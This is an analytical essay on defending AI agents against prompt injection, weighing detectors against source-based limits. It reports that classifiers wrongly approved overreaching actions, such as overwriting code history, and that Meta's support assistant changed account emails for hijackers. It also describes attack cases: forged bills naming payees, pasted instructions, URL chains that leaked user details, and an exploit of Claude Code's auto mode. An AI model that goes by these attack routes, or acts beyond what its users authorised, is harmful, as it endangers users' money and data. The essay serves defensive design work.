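Other attackers gave up on macros. Proofpoint found that criminals kept experimenting and never all adopted a single technique, and Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* describes defenders having to write new detections to keep up. The block worked well against macros, but Proofpoint's figures don't show that fewer people were attacked overall. By the second quarter of 2026, traditional malware made up only 4 to 6 per cent of the malicious attachments and links that Microsoft counted in email. Nearly all the rest tried to trick people into giving away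 their passwords.

### What decided the outcome

| Field | What the source check settles | What scanning still does |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Whether an approved publisher made the file | Finds malware on machines without a strict list, and misuse of approved programs |
| Email | Whether the domain in the From line sent the message | Judges whether the message is fraudulent or unwanted |
| Office macros | Whether the file came from the internet, and whether its source is trusted | Examines macros from trusted places, and other kinds of file |

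The biggest difference between macros and email is how much people need them from strangers. Few people need to run a stranger's macro, so Microsoft could block these macros by default and let companies list exceptions. Most people need email from senders they don't know yet, such as a new customer or a hospital. A mail provider that accepted only known senders would stop most spam but make email far less useful.

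It also matters whether the user still has something useful after a refusal. When Office blocks a macro, the user can still read the document, because the code and the text are separate parts of the file. A mail server has to deliver or withhold a message as a whole, and withholding one from a new customer can lose a sale.

Control over the label also made a large practical difference. Microsoft makes both Windows, which attaches the mark, and Office, which enforces the rule, so one company could change the default for everyone. Sender authentication needed millions of domain owners to publish records, and adoption sped up only when the largest mail providers threatened to reject mail from domains that hadn't.

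A source check can replace scanning only when knowing the source is enough to make the decision. An unknown website is enough reason not to run a downloaded file's macros, but a verified domain name doesn't justify changing where someone's salary goes.

### Where agents differ

Like email systems, agents receive content from strangers, such as bills and enquiries, and they also read web pages. Refusing everything unverified would make an agent nearly useless for many tasks. Agents also lack the separation between content and commands that made the macro rule practical. A sentence in an email can both inform and instruct an agent, and no file format marks which words are the command. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES try to create that separation.

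Cohen (1984) named three kinds of system that might resist viruses: those that share nothing, those that limit both sharing and how far information can pass from one program to the next, and those that cannot interpret information in a general way. Cohen thought only the second was of practical interest. An ordinary agent is none of these, because it reads shared content, passes it into later steps, and can treat any text as an instruction. Labels that follow data through a session take Cohen's second approach by limiting how far a stranger's text can spread.

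Because users' requests are open-ended, nobody can write an allowlist of acceptable sentences. An agent has far fewer tools, so a company can instead list the permitted calls and the permitted sources of their arguments. This works for a payment tool with a payee and an amount. It works badly for a command shell, which poses the same problem for agents as PowerShell does for older allowlists, because it can do almost anything. The gap in OpenCode's Plan mode showed this.

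ClickFix also has a counterpart among agents. If a user copies instructions from a web page and pastes them into her agent's message box, the harness records them as hers because they came through her channel, even though someone else wrote them. An agent that asks for confirmation before a payment would give her another chance to notice the attack, but she may approve the payment because she has already trusted the page.

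Agents are easier to protect than email in one respect. A mail server cannot stop a payroll clerk who believes the forged message, because the clerk changes the salary account in another system. If an agent handles the payroll, its harness receives the proposed change before it takes effect. The harness can require that new account details come from the employee's own login, and then neither the verified Slovak domain nor the wording of the message matters.

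## What is a detector still good for once authority is tracked?

A detector can still sort large numbers of texts and actions with little compute, stop crude attacks early, alert operators to attack campaigns, and help judge content that a user has chosen to rely on. The acceptable error rate for each job depends on what happens after a mistake.

### A cheap filter in front of a slower check

Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A quick filter gives a one-word answer and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons at length before deciding.

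Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted, and 1,000 simulated attempts to send data outside. The figures are percentages.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Quick filter, then slower check | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

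The filter can flag one in 12 harmless actions without causing much trouble, because each false alarm only triggers a slower second check, which clears about 95 per cent of them. Missed dangerous actions are a bigger problem, because the second check runs only on actions the filter flags. The second check also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

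A filter needs a much lower false-alarm rate if a person reviews what it flags. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 per cent refused a plainly dangerous command that the researchers had put in one prompt. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

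### Stopping crude attacks

If a policy engine already refuses payments to unapproved accounts, an attacker can't steal the money by planting a payment request, but the request can still distract the agent and leave the real bill unpaid. A detector that removes the request before the agent reads it lets the agent finish the task. A detector can also protect things the policy doesn't cover, such as the accuracy of a summary.

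Misses are tolerable here because the policy prevents the theft, and false alarms are the main problem. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages per task and any alarm stops the task, the detector can flag at most about one harmless page in 2,000 to keep wrongly stopped tasks to 1 per cent. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.4 per cent of harmless pages in its makers' test, about 28 times that rate.

More false alarms are tolerable when the response to each one is milder. When a probe flags a tool output in Claude Code, the system adds a warning for the agent and still passes the output on. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a mistaken block leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

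### Finding campaigns

An operator can use a detector to find attack campaigns even if it misses many injections. If an attacker sends 20 different versions of an injection and the detector has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each one, it has about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The operator can then use details from that one, such as the account the attacker wants paid, to find the others. The advantage disappears if all 20 are identical. False alarms take staff time, but staff can group alerts by sender or destination and investigate only the clusters.

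A policy engine's refusals are useful evidence too. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to log a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls may reveal it early. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording whether the system blocked an attempt or the action went through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google also notifies users about injections, as one of the layers announced in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

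### Judging content the user relies on

When a user is comparing suppliers, source tracking can't show whether a brochure is honest. A detector can look for signs of manipulation, but its error rate may be high. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It describes an injection that read like a routine office email about restructuring and worked in 50 per cent of tests.

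If the user chooses the supplier herself, a detector that misses half the misleading claims still helps her, as long as she doesn't treat a missing warning as proof that a claim is honest. A false alarm takes her only a moment to check. The same error rates would be far too high for an agent that places the order itself, because nobody would check the claims the detector missed.

### What the large companies run

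The main companies combine detection with limits that don't depend on a text's content. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the security layers around Google's browsing agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for developers, not a product.

| Product or rule | Detection and judgement by models | Limits on actions or access |
|---|---|---|
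| Claude Code auto mode | A probe scans tool outputs; a classifier approves or blocks actions | A fixed list of safe tools skips the classifier; user rules still apply, except those allowing arbitrary code |
| ChatGPT | Safety training makes the model refuse most attacks | Safe Url checks whether a link would send out information from the conversation, then asks the user or blocks it |
| Chrome's agent | A classifier scans every page; a separate model vets each action | Restrictions on which sites the agent can use; confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites |
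| Meta's Rule of Two | Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall as optional additions | An agent may have at most two of three risky properties without supervision |

Google also puts a series of classifiers in the first layer of defenses for Workspace Studio, its tool for building office agents. The other layers include identity isolation, administrators' controls and user confirmation. Microsoft's guidance, as the security company Straiker quotes it, is to "reduce the agent's ability to cause harm even when successfully manipulated". Microsoft's products have not always achieved this. Willison reports that Copilot Cowork could email a user's own inbox without approval, and that opening one of those emails could leak the user's files.

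None of these companies claims to have solved injection. Meta calls it a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models, and OpenAI describes its link protections as part of an ongoing engineering problem, "not a one-time fix". Gavish, at Google, takes the same view. Anthropic is the most confident, reporting that auto mode matched or beat human review on every measure it tested, but it accepts that the mode doesn't eliminate risk.

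The companies' documents don't describe any mainstream product with CaMeL's fixed plan and source checks. Chrome comes closest. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that Chrome's User Alignment Critic is partly inspired by CaMeL. The critic is a separate model that receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. It still relies on a model's judgement and doesn't check where a payee came from, so, like Task Shield, it would probably approve a forged bill. Chrome's agent would try to pause before paying, so the user might notice the wrong account.

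Some products already use narrower source rules. Claude's web-fetching tool originally opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, used addresses on fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening those addresses, so a hostile page can no longer supply the next one.

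### Limits first, or detection good enough?

The NCSC argues that designers should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that restricts what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text out. It agrees that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. It warns against lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase indefinitely, and against products that claim to stop injection. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

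OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications. The ranking isn't evidence for either detection or authority tracking, but OWASP also lists excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. The remedy for that is to limit the agent.

Meta's rule concerns three properties of an agent: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things and communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three in one session must be supervised, for example through human approval. A banking agent that reads bills and pays them has all three. The rule is simpler than source tracking because it doesn't require knowing which value came from whom, but it would also require approval for a payment to an account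 the user typed herself. Meta applies the rule only until research makes it possible to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Even then, a bank would need to know who may change a payee.

Willison thinks a high catch rate is not enough for security because an attacker can look for the attacks that get through. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he points out that it would have allowed the other 11 per cent. He is also unconvinced by any protection that relies on AI, since its behaviour varies and an attacker may be able to subvert it. About 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret from an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He took this as evidence that models have become harder to fool, but not as a guarantee. He prefers restrictions such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network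 requests whatever the model has read. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection could still affect the accuracy of a reply in that mode.

Anthropic's case for detection depends on what detection replaces. In Claude Code, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and for those users a classifier that misses 17 per cent of overreaching actions is a large improvement. Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day.

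Strict limits also make agents less useful. The person who proposed one restriction cited by the NCSC acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Meta expects its rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve anything. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less governed tools. These are good reasons to accept detection where mistakes are easy to undo. Auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit project files without a classifier check because version control keeps the old copies, whereas a bank transfer to a stranger is much harder to reverse.

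### When a low score becomes permission

Straiker recommends treating all outside content as untrusted until a detection layer has evaluated it. This is sound advice if a low detector score only sends the text on to the next check, but dangerous if it also makes the text trusted. A forged bill that passed the detector would then gain the authority to name a payee.

Suppose 100 fraudulent payment requests reach an agent. A source policy alone would let two through, and a detector alone would miss ten. If every payment must pass both checks, at most two succeed. If the company lets a low detector score override the policy, perhaps to spare users some confirmations, at least ten succeed. Requiring an even lower score for the override might not help much, since the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed scored close to zero.

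Chrome's page classifier avoids this problem because it can block an action but can't authorise one. But blocking can also cause harm. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode let the agent start a malicious program. In a few runs, the agent noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

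In a larger evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. The attackers had optimised their injections against an older model, Opus 4.7. With permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest models. The result is good evidence that those models resist these injections, but it is weak evidence about the classifier, because almost no attacks would have succeeded without it.

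Auto mode does let the classifier approve actions, and its known errors show why this is risky. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the change's history.

Some attacks contain nothing suspicious to detect. In June 2026 Willison wrote about hackers who took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to the accounts. An account's owner could have made the same request in the same words. The assistant should have been unable to change the address until a separate check confirmed that the requester owned the account.
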